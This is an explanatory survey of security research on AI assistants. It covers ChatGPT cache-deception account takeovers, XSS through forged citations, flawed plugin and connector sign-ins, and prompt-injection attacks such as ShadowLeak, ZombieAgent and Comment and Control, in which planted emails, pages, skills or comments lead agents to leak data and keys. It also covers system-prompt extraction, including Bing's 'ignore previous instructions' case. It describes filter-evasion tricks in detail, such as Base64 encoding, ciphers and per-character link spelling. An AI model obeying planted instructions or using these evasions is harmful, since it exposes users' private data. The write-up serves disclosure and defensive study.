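Nagli then tested whether the server would accept a false file extension. According to DarkRelay's *Account Takeover vulnerability in ChatGPT*, which retells his steps, `session.css` produced an error, but `session/test.css` returned the same data as the real session address. Cloudflare's cache stored that response as a style sheet. Nagli could confirm this from a line in the cache's response that showed when he was receiving a stored copy.

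The victim had to open one link while logged in. The attacker then requested the same address from the same region, to reach the same cache, and read the token in the stored copy. Nagli announced the flaw on March 24, 2023, and wrote that an attacker could take over an account and see its chat history and billing information without the owner noticing. Paganini (2023) quotes his explanation in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*.

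OpenAI responded by adding a pattern to keep the cache from storing the session address. *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Security Vulnerability That Caused Extended Downtime* (2023) reports that a first patch came within 45 minutes of Nagli's message and a second within 90, but the pattern covered only one address. Under the rules Cloudflare had published, a "no-store" instruction in the server's response would normally have kept the token out of the cache, whatever the address. Either ChatGPT's server did not send one, or a cache setting overrode it.

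The same article wrongly attributes ChatGPT's outage on March 20 to Nagli's flaw. The outage followed a bug in an open-source library, which showed some users other people's data without any attack. OpenAI estimated that this bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2 percent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a figure the article wrongly applies to Nagli's flaw. The Hacker News (2023) correctly treats Nagli's flaw and the outage as separate.

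### Fathi's way around the fix

Ayoub Fathi, another security researcher, studied the fix and soon found a way to use the same attack on a different address, which returned the titles of a user's conversations. He added two encoded line-break characters to the address, followed by an invented file name ending in .css. If a logged-in victim opened the link, the cache stored the victim's list of titles, and the attacker could fetch it. The link Fathi published requested up to 20 titles.

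The line breaks probably made the server ignore the rest of the file path while the cache still matched a name ending in .css. Paganini, who quotes Fathi's post, does not explain why they worked, but PortSwigger's guide lists an encoded line break among the characters that can truncate a URL this way.

Fathi then changed his link again and got past the fix for the original account takeover. Arghire reports in *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* that the method worked on all of ChatGPT's APIs, the addresses from which its web page fetches data, so an attacker could read full chats and the account's status as well as conversation titles. Neither Arghire nor Paganini says that Fathi reached the access token. But if his link worked on the session address, as Arghire's account implies, it should have exposed the token too.

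Fathi worked with OpenAI until it had fixed all of these issues, and OpenAI also fixed what Nagli reported. Neither received a reward, because OpenAI had no bounty program at the time. Nagli praised OpenAI's quick response but criticized the lack of a program. OpenAI opened one 18 days after his announcement.

Because OpenAI did not yet have a bug bounty program, Nagli and Fathi were not bound by program rules, and they explained their attacks on Twitter, including the addresses they had used. When the program opened, it prohibited researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the ban was shortsighted because the public should know about dangerous flaws that a company decides not to fix.

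### Harel's "wildcard" variant

A researcher named Harel described another way to reach the access token in *ChatGPT Account Takeover - Wildcard Web Cache Deception*, published in February 2024. This attack did not need a false file ending, because a cache can also store everything in a particular folder, whatever the files' endings. "Wildcard" refers to a rule of that kind. Harel found one for the folder that held conversations users had shared by public link. Storing copies of those pages would have seemed harmless, since they were already public.

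Suppose the library's cache stores everything in `library.example/covers`, the folder of book cover pictures. An attacker can write the address `library.example/covers/..%2floans`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder" and `%2f` is an encoded slash. The server decodes the slash, leaves the covers folder and returns the victim's loans. The cache does not decode it, so it treats the address as a file in the covers folder and stores the response. The attacker has to encode the slash because the victim's browser would otherwise simplify the address to `library.example/loans` before sending it, and the cache would not store that page.

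For ChatGPT, the hidden destination was the session address. Again, the victim had to open one link, and the attacker got the token, which gave them control of the account.

Harel's finding was useful well beyond ChatGPT. The attack ranks ninth in Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*, which a community vote and a panel of experts selected from 121 nominations. Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, writes that Harel's articles were a fundamental inspiration for the company's own work on caches. That work, published in August (PortSwigger, 2024), found that Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Fastly all apply folder rules before resolving encoded paths like the one in the library example. A website behind one of these caches can leak private pages if it has a folder rule and its server resolves such paths, as the widely used server software Nginx does.

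OpenAI had a bounty program by then, and Harel received $6,500. According to TechTarget, this was the top of the ordinary range for a single flaw when the program opened. GBHackers lists it as the most a P1, or critical, report could earn at the time. The amount was well below the program's overall maximum, which seems consistent with an attack that could take over an account, but only if its owner opened a link.

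Kettle does not say how OpenAI fixed this flaw. PortSwigger's general advice is to mark every server response generated for a particular user as "private" and "no-store," and to make sure no cache rule overrides those instructions. This should have stopped all three attacks, since the cache would not have stored the response however it interpreted the address. Cloudflare's preferred remedy in 2017 was for websites to reject addresses that do not exist. That would have stopped Nagli's link, but probably not Harel's, which led to a real page once the server decoded it.

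### Imperva's code in a citation

Ron Masas, a researcher at the security company Imperva, used a different method, cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets their own code to run on someone else's website. The browser treats the code as part of that site, so it can generally do whatever the logged-in user can do there. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes two such flaws in ChatGPT, along with several smaller ones that Masas needed to make them useful.

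The first involved files that users upload. When ChatGPT quoted a file, it added a citation icon, and clicking the icon opened the file in the browser. If the file was a web page, the browser displayed it as one and tried to run any code inside. ChatGPT's content security policy initially blocked Masas's code.

The policy made an exception for code that carried a nonce, a string that a website is supposed to change every time it sends a page. An attacker cannot predict a string that keeps changing, so only the site's own code should carry the right one. ChatGPT's nonce never changed. Masas found the same string when he used another account and another internet address, so he copied it into his file. His code then ran when he clicked the citation.

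So far Masas could attack only himself, because a victim would have had to upload the malicious file. He tried sharing the conversation, but only the account that had uploaded a file could open that file. He got around this with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT whose creators can attach files for the model to consult. Masas found that any user who knew the right identifiers could download a public GPT's files, so he needed a shared conversation whose citation pointed to a file in his own GPT.

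ChatGPT's server let Masas forge a citation. When a user sends a message, the browser labels it as coming from the user. Masas changed the label to "assistant," and the server accepted his text as if ChatGPT had written it. It also accepted citation details that only ChatGPT should have been able to set. He pointed the citation to his public file and shared the conversation. When he opened it from a second account and clicked the citation, his code ran there. OpenAI fixed this by making the citation icon open the file's download address directly instead of building a page from the file's contents.

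The second flaw was in citations of websites. ChatGPT's page used whatever address the citation contained, so Masas forged a citation with code in place of a web address. Because ChatGPT opened these links in a new tab, the code would run only if the user held down a key while clicking. To get a victim to do that, he put the shared conversation in an invisible frame on his own website and displayed instructions over it to hold the Command key and click. Visitors would see only the instructions, but their click would land on the citation.

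Browsers limit a framed site's access to its cookies and stored data, so the victim was effectively logged out of ChatGPT inside the frame. To get around this, Masas's code, which was now running as part of ChatGPT's own site, created a new page there and sent the whole browser window to it. Because the new page wasn't inside another website's frame, the browser gave it access to the victim's login, and Masas could take over the account.

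OpenAI fixed the second flaw within a few hours by allowing only web, email and telephone addresses in citation links. Imperva thanks OpenAI for its quick response but does not say whether it received a reward for the report.

### Why the attacks did not need the model

The cache attacks relied on a login system, a cache and a link. They did not depend on how ChatGPT generated its answers, and the victim did not have to send a message. All three findings are therefore conventional, and a model that resisted every malicious instruction would not have prevented the attacks.

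Imperva's case is less obviously an ordinary web flaw, because citations are part of how a chat assistant answers. In Masas's first test, ChatGPT had to quote the uploaded file before there was a citation to click. The finished attack did not need this, since he wrote the citation himself and the server accepted it. Ynetnews' *Israeli research reveals ChatGPT weak spots, saves millions from being hacked* links the second flaw to ChatGPT's ability to read websites, and says the researchers embedded their code in a malicious one. That could sound like prompt injection, but in Imperva's account the website displayed ChatGPT in a frame, and the model did not have to read the site. Masas told Ynetnews that many websites have such problems.

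A product's AI features can still create new places for conventional flaws. Without them, ChatGPT would not have had a folder of shared conversations or files attached to GPTs, and researchers also found account flaws in how its plugins signed users in. But these were familiar mistakes with established remedies. Engineers can test whether a cache stores a page or a link accepts code, and expect the same result each time. This helps explain why OpenAI fixed Nagli's and Masas's flaws within hours, while its defenses against image leaks were still changing more than two years after the first report.

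### What a chat history adds to an account takeover

A ChatGPT account can contain years of questions about an illness, a divorce or an employer's unreleased product. OpenAI gives this as a reason for stronger protection in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), and adds that an account may be at the center of connected tools and workflows. An intruder might then be able to act in other services as well as read old conversations.

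Other AI chat services have exposed chat histories through ordinary web flaws. In May 2026, mdpsec described one at an unnamed news site whose readers could share conversations by link. The site's server revealed the sharer's internal user number to anyone who looked up the link, and then accepted that number in place of a login. Someone who received one shared conversation could therefore read all of the sharer's other conversations. The flaw was serious because such chats, as mdpsec notes, routinely cover health, money, family, employers and politics.

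Criminals already sell session tokens like those the cache attacks exposed. Okta, which sells login systems, studied the trade in stolen tokens and access keys for AI services. Malware collects them from infected computers, and criminals advertise them on forums and messaging platforms. A buyer can often reuse a token to get past the login.

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, introduced on April 30, 2026, is an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. A passkey would not have stopped any of the three cache attacks, because they all began after the victim had logged in. The setting also shortens sessions, which would leave a thief less time to use a stolen token. Its alerts about new logins may be less useful against these attacks, since someone who reuses a token does not log in.

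Imperva's follow-up study, *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, examined what an attacker could do after getting into a ChatGPT account. It found that the intruder could keep manipulating the assistant's answers after the token had expired, and could use this for scams or to steal more data. The break-in could be entirely conventional, but this later stage depends on ChatGPT continuing to follow planted instructions whenever the owner uses it.

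## What went wrong in plugins, connectors and agent tools?

An attacker who takes over a ChatGPT account may also reach the services its owner has connected to it, such as Gmail or GitHub. Researchers have found ways to reach those services, or the data in them, without taking over the account. Some found mistakes in how an assistant and another service set up their connection. Others planted text that got the model to misuse a connection that had been set up correctly.

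### How an assistant gets permission

A connector lets an assistant read from another service or act in it. OpenAI called its first connectors plugins and later offered "actions" inside custom GPTs. Connectors generally reach private accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets users allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password.

Suppose Mira wants an assistant to read her calendar. She clicks "Connect," and the assistant sends her browser to the calendar's website, where she logs in and approves the access. The calendar sends her browser back to the assistant with a short code in the web address. The assistant's server sends the code to the calendar, which returns an access token. The server attaches this token to every later request, and the calendar responds as if Mira had made the request herself.

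The assistant has to check who started the connection, because an attacker could begin one and trick Mira into finishing it. To prevent this, the assistant usually puts a random string in its first request and checks that the same string comes back with the code, in the same browser. The calendar has to check whose account it is connecting. It should issue a code only for the person who has logged in, and send that code only to the assistant.

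Someone also has to check that Mira approved the assistant's later actions, at least before it deletes an appointment or emails a colleague. OAuth does not show whether she approved a particular action. The token proves that Mira connected her calendar, but the assistant uses the same token whether a request came from her or from instructions in a stranger's email.

### Plugins that connected the wrong people

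Salt Security (2024), which sells API security, publicly disclosed three kinds of flaw in ChatGPT plugins on March 13, 2024. Its researchers had reported them to OpenAI in July 2023 and to plugin developers that September, according to SC Media.

ChatGPT did not properly check who had started a plugin's installation. An attacker could write a plugin, obtain an approval code for it and send the victim a link containing the code. If the victim clicked, ChatGPT installed the plugin on the victim's account with the attacker's credentials. The attacker could then use the plugin to instruct ChatGPT to forward almost anything in the chat, and could read what arrived, including passwords, according to the passages of Salt's full report in Security Affairs' *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*. Tying each installation to a random string held by the browser that started it should have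 prevented this, because the victim's browser would not have had the matching string.

PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, did not check whose account it was connecting. During installation, an attacker could put another person's user ID into the request, and PluginLab would issue a code that represented that person. The victim did not have to click on anything. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, linked ChatGPT to GitHub, so an attacker could use the code to open the victim's GitHub repositories, which store the files of their programming projects.

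Several other plugins did not check the return address in a login link, so an attacker could insert their own and send the link to a victim. The plugin then sent the victim's code to the attacker, who could use it to take over the victim's account with the plugin.

All three are conventional flaws that can occur wherever two websites connect accounts, but the first was more useful to an attacker in ChatGPT because a chat assistant will pass a user's messages to installed plugins. Salt Security wrote that OpenAI and the developers fixed the flaws quickly and that it had seen no evidence of real attacks, but it did not mention a reward.

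### From a web page to the user's email

In May 2023, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used plugins the victim had chosen and connected correctly. He had noticed that when ChatGPT opened a web page containing text about flights, it started a search with the Expedia plugin, although the user had not asked for one. A flight search is harmless, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email and files and act in many other services.

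Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack that starts when the victim asks ChatGPT to visit a page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Instructions on the page make ChatGPT fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarize it in 20 words and add the summary to a web address. ChatGPT then opens that address with WebPilot, and the attacker's server records the summary. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called the attack the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins.

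Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older web attack. In the older attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as an instruction to change a router's settings, but the attacker generally cannot read the reply. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that ChatGPT does read the reply and has several ways to send it to an attacker, so a plugin that can only look things up is also at risk.

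Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm an action while logged in. A confirmation link in the chat without a login would have offered little protection, because the attacker who planted the request for the email could also have planted an instruction for ChatGPT to open the link.

OpenAI then adopted a rule to reject plugins that took actions without asking the user. Rehberger doubted that anyone was enforcing it. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably had access to someone's account. He tried a few of these and found more that were vulnerable. Through one, Chat with Code, a malicious page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI at least four times in the preceding months, with little or no response, and that he could not reach some plugin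 developers. OpenAI eventually removed Chat with Code from its store.

Removing one plugin did not address the others, and Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build a confirmation step into ChatGPT so that developers would not each have to invent their own. His old demonstrations later stopped working when ChatGPT browsed the web. But slightly different wording brought the automatic tool calls back, according to Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*.

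### A GPT that could query OpenAI's own network

Actions, which followed plugins, had a flaw that exposed OpenAI rather than its users. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found it in 2025 while building a custom GPT. The creator of a GPT enters the address of an outside service, and OpenAI's servers contact that address when the GPT uses the action. OpenAI did not properly check these addresses.

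This allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Krut made OpenAI's server send requests to internal addresses. A company's firewall keeps outsiders from reaching these addresses but often lets the company's own servers through. The services in Microsoft Teams and Bing that helped leak data from Copilot would also fetch an address supplied by a stranger, but those attacks used them to send data out.

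One such address was the local address of the metadata service in Azure, the Microsoft cloud service on which OpenAI was running this part of ChatGPT. The metadata service gives programs on an Azure machine temporary access tokens, so they can prove their identity to a database or file store without the risk of storing a password on the machine. Krut had ChatGPT query this service and obtained the token for ChatGPT's Azure identity. With it he could have reached the cloud infrastructure underneath ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. The extent of his access would have depended on what OpenAI allowed that identity to do, which the article does not specify.

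Krut reported the flaw through Bugcrowd. He said that OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly, but SecurityWeek could not establish whether he received a reward. This is another conventional finding, because the GPT's creator chose the address and so the attack did not require manipulating the model.

LibreChat, an open-source program modeled on ChatGPT, had the same flaw in its actions feature. By default, it did not limit which services an agent could contact, according to GCVE's *LibreChat is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery due to missing restrictions* (2026). The assistant TheLibrarian.io refused to open private addresses, but it left the decision to its model. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025) reports that the model rejected "localhost," a computer's name for itself, but then accepted the same destination in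 an encoded form. Ordinary code can avoid this mistake by working out where an address leads before deciding whether to open it.

### ShadowLeak and its sequel

In ShadowLeak, Radware's attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a planted email made the agent leak an employee's details by using its permissions to read Gmail and browse the web. The user had properly granted those permissions, and the attack did not depend on a faulty connection.

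The agent blocked both a plain instruction to send the data and one that presented the transfer as the user's own request. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it instead of opening it. Radware's researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and found one that opened addresses directly. They could also read parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt had failed.

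They told the agent to use that tool and to keep trying if the connection failed. This sometimes worked, but the agent often opened the address without the personal data. In the version that succeeded, they used the email to tell the agent to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. The encoding was Base64, which anyone can reverse. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before the request reached a later safety layer, which therefore received only what looked like a meaningless string. The researchers report success in every repeated test but do not say how many tests they ran.

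In an image leak, the data leaves through the user's browser, where an employer's security software may detect it. In this attack, the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so neither the user nor the employer could see it. Radware argues that shared documents, calendar invitations and GitHub issues could carry the same instructions, although it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

OpenAI afterwards stopped ChatGPT from changing a web address before opening it, so an email could no longer ask it to add a name to the end of a link. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes getting around this with an email that listed ready-made addresses, which ChatGPT opened one at a time to spell out the secret. Radware made a version of each address for each position to keep the characters in order. Spelling ten characters this way takes 360 addresses, and ChatGPT never has to open the same one twice, so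 Rehberger's proposal to block repeated addresses within a session would not have stopped the attack.

Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The email told ChatGPT to send the addresses of the user's correspondents to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same message to each of them. In another variant, a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Radware reported all this on September 26, 2025, less than two months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

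### Links as a keyboard

Claude's web tool already limited the model to addresses that appeared in the user's message, in search results, or in a link on a page Claude had fetched. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that an attacker could exploit the permission to follow links by making each link stand for a character, so that Claude spelled out text by opening them in sequence.

Ayush Paul, a software developer, asked Claude to open an address on his own site that ended in his name, but Claude's web-fetching tool blocked the request. He then made a home page with a link for each letter. The page for "a" linked to "aa," "ab" and so on, and his server created further pages as Claude needed them. When he asked Claude to spell his name by following the links, the server recorded each page Claude opened until it had the full name. The tool allowed this because every address Claude opened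 had appeared on a page it had already fetched.

Paul still had to get Claude to do this without the user asking. Claude treated blunt instructions and a fake loyalty program as suspicious. He had more success with a coffee shop's website that appeared to be behind a Cloudflare security check. The supposed check required AI assistants to identify their user by finding the user's name, letter by letter. Paul's server showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the link to inspect it would probably have seen nothing odd.

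Claude revealed Paul's name, employer and home city. This did not require the user to connect an email account, because Claude keeps a summary of past conversations and can search the conversations themselves. Paul notes that some of those details are answers to common security questions.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. According to Willison, Anthropic did not pay Paul, saying it had already found the problem internally. Since September 2025, Anthropic had disclosed in its developer documentation that Claude could open URLs from earlier fetches, and it warned of some "residual risk." This shows that Anthropic knew its rule was imperfect, but not that it had thought of this attack.

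Another researcher, Aonan Guan, got the same answer about a hole in Claude Code's sandbox, which is meant to limit what the agent's commands can do. Guan reported it on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. *Even Claude agrees* says Anthropic had published the corrected code and shipped it on March 31, so outsiders can check the claim. Guan did not dispute the timeline. For Paul's report, Willison cites only Anthropic's own statement.

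### Copilot Cowork's two ways out

Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, files and chats, asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that the agent did not ask when the message was addressed to the user, and that images in those messages could leak data.

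PromptArmor hid malicious instructions in five of the 81 lines of a skill, a file describing how the agent should do a particular task. Users often download skills from the internet. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent files and put them into image addresses in a Teams message. The links worked without a login, so anyone who received them could download the files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. A user might also schedule a weekly review to run automatically, with nobody watching.

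PromptArmor published this as a risk of the product's design, since each part had worked as Microsoft intended. It reported a separate flaw to Microsoft on June 24, 2026. Cowork runs code in a sandbox without internet access, but the service that moved files in and out of the sandbox would fetch any address a script supplied. A malicious script in a skill could collect an attacker's commands through this service, run them, and send back the results in another address. PromptArmor read a user's Outlook messages this way. Clicking "stop" did not end the attack, because background programs kept running. Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had dealt with the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

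Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outside traffic to a list of approved domains, including Anthropic's own, where developers can upload files. Willison recounts that in January 2026, PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's access key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The restriction did not check whose account was receiving the files.

### Coding agents that read strangers' comments

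The clearest record of bounty payments in 2026 is for coding agents. GitHub lets developers run automatic jobs whenever someone proposes a change or reports a problem, and some of these jobs now use an AI agent. On a public project, almost anyone can write the title or comment that the agent reads. The agent may also have access to secret keys it needs for its work.

Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, called their attack "Comment and Control." SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In Google's case, text planted in a problem report and its comments made the agent publish its access key on the project's public page. An attacker could read the key there on GitHub, without needing a server to receive it.

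Google paid $1,337 for that finding, according to Guan's account as reproduced by ThreatCluster. GitHub's agent had three further defenses, which removed secrets from its environment, scanned its output for secrets and blocked unapproved network connections, but Guan got past all three. Anthropic and GitHub also paid. None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. Customers running older versions might therefore not have known they needed to update.

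Anthropic responded differently to a later report about Claude Code, saying the product was working as designed. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80 percent of attempts after a user asked it to summarize a page. Perhaps Anthropic expects a developer to supervise Claude Code, whereas the GitHub jobs run unattended. But a developer who asks for a summary has little reason to expect the agent to run code.

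Coding agents can also reach other services through MCP servers, programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In 2025 the security company Zenity attacked Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, through an MCP server for Jira. Companies use Jira to track problems, and many automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets. Zenity put hidden instructions in a ticket and, at least some of the time, Cursor followed them and leaked an access token from the developer's files. The instructions described what the token looked like instead of calling it a token, because models often refuse to steal tokens.

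Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only servers with trusted content. Willison thinks that advice is hard to follow in practice, and the Jira case supports him. A company may trust its own Jira server completely, but the server passes on text from anyone who writes to customer support.

OpenAI's safety bounty explicitly covers MCP, though researchers must follow the terms of any other company involved. An attack like Zenity's might not meet the program's requirement that attacks work at least 50 percent of the time, even though an attacker who can send many support emails needs only one to work.

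### AI browsers and forged clicks

AI browsers can act on websites where the user is already logged in. In October 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid faint text in an image on a web page. When a user gave Perplexity's Comet browser a screenshot of the page, the model read the text, looked up the user's email address in their account settings and sent it to an outside site. Another AI browser, Fellou, opened Gmail and leaked the subject of a recent message just from visiting a malicious page. The developer Simon Willison could not tell from Brave's article whether either company had fixed its product.

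The Claude for Chrome browser extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. It did not check that a person had made the click, even though browsers already distinguish real clicks from simulated ones. Manifold Security found that another extension could forge a click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack did not require deceiving the model, because the forged click made the task appear to come from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

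### Missing checks and misused permission

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if someone without authority can trick it into using its own authority for them. In May 2026, VentureBeat applied the term to several findings about Claude and wrote that no single patch addressed them all. That is unsurprising, because the term covers two problems with different remedies. In some cases, the software never checked whether a request was authorized. In others, the authorization was valid, but the model used it for someone else's purpose.

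| Case | Main cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin installation | No check on who started it | Fixed |
| PluginLab | No check on whose account it was | Fixed |
| Custom GPT actions | No adequate check on the address | Fixed, payment unclear |
| Copilot Cowork's file service | No adequate check on the address | Fixed after 56 days |
| Zapier plugin | Model misused email access | Zapier added a confirmation |
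| ShadowLeak | Model misused email and web access | Fixed, payment unknown |
| Claude's page fetching | Model misused permission to follow links | Links restricted, no reward |
| "Comment and Control" | Models misused access to keys | All three vendors paid |
| Cursor with Jira | Model misused access to files | "Known issue" |

The attack that used Copilot Cowork's messages to the user belongs in both groups because it needed both a planted skill that misled the model and Microsoft's exception to the approval rule.

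A missing check is easier to fix because the software usually has the information it needs. PluginLab could compare the user ID in a request with the logged-in user's ID. OpenAI could refuse addresses inside its own network. As with the cache flaws, engineers can test the fix by repeating the attack.

In ShadowLeak there was nothing comparable to look up. The Gmail token was valid, the user had asked the agent to read the mail, and the agent was allowed to open web pages. But a stranger's email led the agent to open that particular page, and an ordinary web request does not record what led to it. Radware's failed attempts show that training the model to be suspicious helped, but the researchers could keep rewording the email until it worked.

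Vendors have therefore tended to limit what a misled model can do, which makes their products less useful. Claude can no longer follow a link from one fetched page to the next, which is a normal part of research. Zapier's confirmation interrupts people who want a task done for them. Microsoft may have exempted messages to the user to avoid such interruptions, and PromptArmor then used the exemption.

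Easier fixes can still be slow. Microsoft took eight weeks to close the hole in Cowork's file service, compared with the 81 days OpenAI needed for ZombieAgent. Fixes for missing checks can also be incomplete. Ayoub Fathi, for example, got past OpenAI's first patch for its cache.

Vendors sometimes respond to a report by retiring the feature. Anthropic's Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. An extension in an employee's browser at home could therefore run code on their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman notes that Claude Code's remote control and Claude Cowork still let a web session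 direct an agent on the user's machine.

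## What have reports shown about system prompts and memory?

Since 2023, researchers have been getting assistants to reveal their system prompts, mostly without earning a reward. They have also planted false memories. An assistant's memory is text that it writes as it learns about the user, and the model receives this text before the user's message, as it does the system prompt. OpenAI first treated false memories as a question of model behavior, and fixed part of the problem only after a researcher showed that a single planted memory could cause every later conversation to leak.

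### Why a model can repeat its prompt

Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a chat assistant on February 7, 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the "beginning of the document above." It replied with its system prompt. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023) explains that the model processes the whole conversation as a single document and predicts how it will continue. The chat page doesn't show the developer's instructions to the user, but they are the start of that document, so the model can copy them as easily as it can quote the user.

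The prompt included the assistant's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Willison (2023) quoted another rule at the time, which was to refuse requests for the assistant's rules because they were "confidential and permanent." Like the Colab prompt's instruction not to render images, these rules were only text that the model weighed against the user's request.

A model can invent a system prompt, just as ChatGPT could have invented the medical record in Uzonyi's report. But another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list on February 9 by posing as an OpenAI developer, and two different requests are unlikely to produce the same long invention. Microsoft confirmed on February 14 that the prompt was genuine. Liu's original wording had stopped working by February 10, but he soon found another that worked.

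### What leaked prompts contain

Much of the Bing prompt covered tone and content, which was of little use to an attacker. For example, it required "informative, visual, logical, and actionable" answers and prohibited jokes that could hurt a group of people. Colab's prompt was more useful to Johann Rehberger because it had a rule against images, which suggested that the chat page would load them if the model included them in its answers.

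Prompts can also name the tools a model can use. Zenity Labs' *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot started to print its prompt and then withdrew the answer, presumably because a filter had recognized the text. The researchers then asked for the prompt in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and the answer stayed on the screen. The decoded text named a function called search_enterprise, which Copilot uses to find a company's files and emails. Zenity later learned that this was not the full prompt, so a convincing leak may still be incomplete.

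Rehberger once got Copilot's system prompt by asking for it in German. Microsoft later blocked that request, and Copilot also refused to list its tools, but he got their names by having it write them into a structured document. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), one tool was called record_memory. Another, for writing documents, made him wonder whether Copilot could display web pages inside a chat. He found that it could, through a separate feature, and used both discoveries in an attack on Copilot's memory.

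A model's answers can reveal hidden features too. Varonis asked the consumer version of Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, then asked follow-up questions about each refusal. In one refusal, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting for links and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. When the researchers tried the setting, it still worked. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) does not say whether the model got this information from its system prompt or its training, so the case is not clearly a prompt leak. It does show that a vendor may not know everything its assistant can reveal about the product.

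*From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster for the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, describes extracting even more from a live customer support chatbot without logging in: the full system prompt, the internal descriptions of its tools and details of its infrastructure. A bug bounty program had authorized the testing, but the poster's summary does not mention a payment.

### Is a leaked prompt a vulnerability?

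Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. The reasoning behind such a rule is that a prompt should not contain anything harmful to disclose. Passwords should be kept on a server, and ordinary code should control what a user may do. If the developer follows this advice, someone who reads the prompt learns how the assistant should behave but gains no access to anyone's data.

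Microsoft typically pays nothing for system prompt leaks, but its reason has changed. In December 2024, it listed attacks that "supposedly leak" the prompt under model hallucination, which implied that the leaked text might not be real. Under the current terms of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, attacks that aim to leak any part of the prompt typically earn nothing, so proving that the text is genuine would not help. Microsoft applied the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot in a bounty program for a hacking event in early 2026. OpenAI's original program excluded the content of a model's responses unless it had a further, "directly verifiable security impact," according to TechTarget.

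The security engineer John Russell challenged this position after reporting four issues in Copilot, one of which exposed the system prompt through prompt injection. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as closing all four because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities." TecnetOne describes the argument that followed over whether such behavior is a flaw or a known limitation of language models.

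Researchers who want prompt leaks treated as vulnerabilities argue that a prompt helps an attacker plan. *LLM07*, a guide from the security company F5, compares a leaked prompt to a proprietary application's source code. Rehberger's work on Copilot supports this, since he learned where to look from the tool names. But the harm came from what an outsider could make the tools do. Hiding their names would have delayed him at most, and a proper check on the tools would have protected users even if the names were public.

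The stronger argument for paying is that some prompts do contain secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a model's system prompt. They used a second model to attack the first in rounds of ten attempts, rewording whatever had come closest. When they added an order never to reveal credentials, the first severe leak came in round 49. Putting security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt delayed it until round 277. With no added defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all three secrets within 300 rounds.

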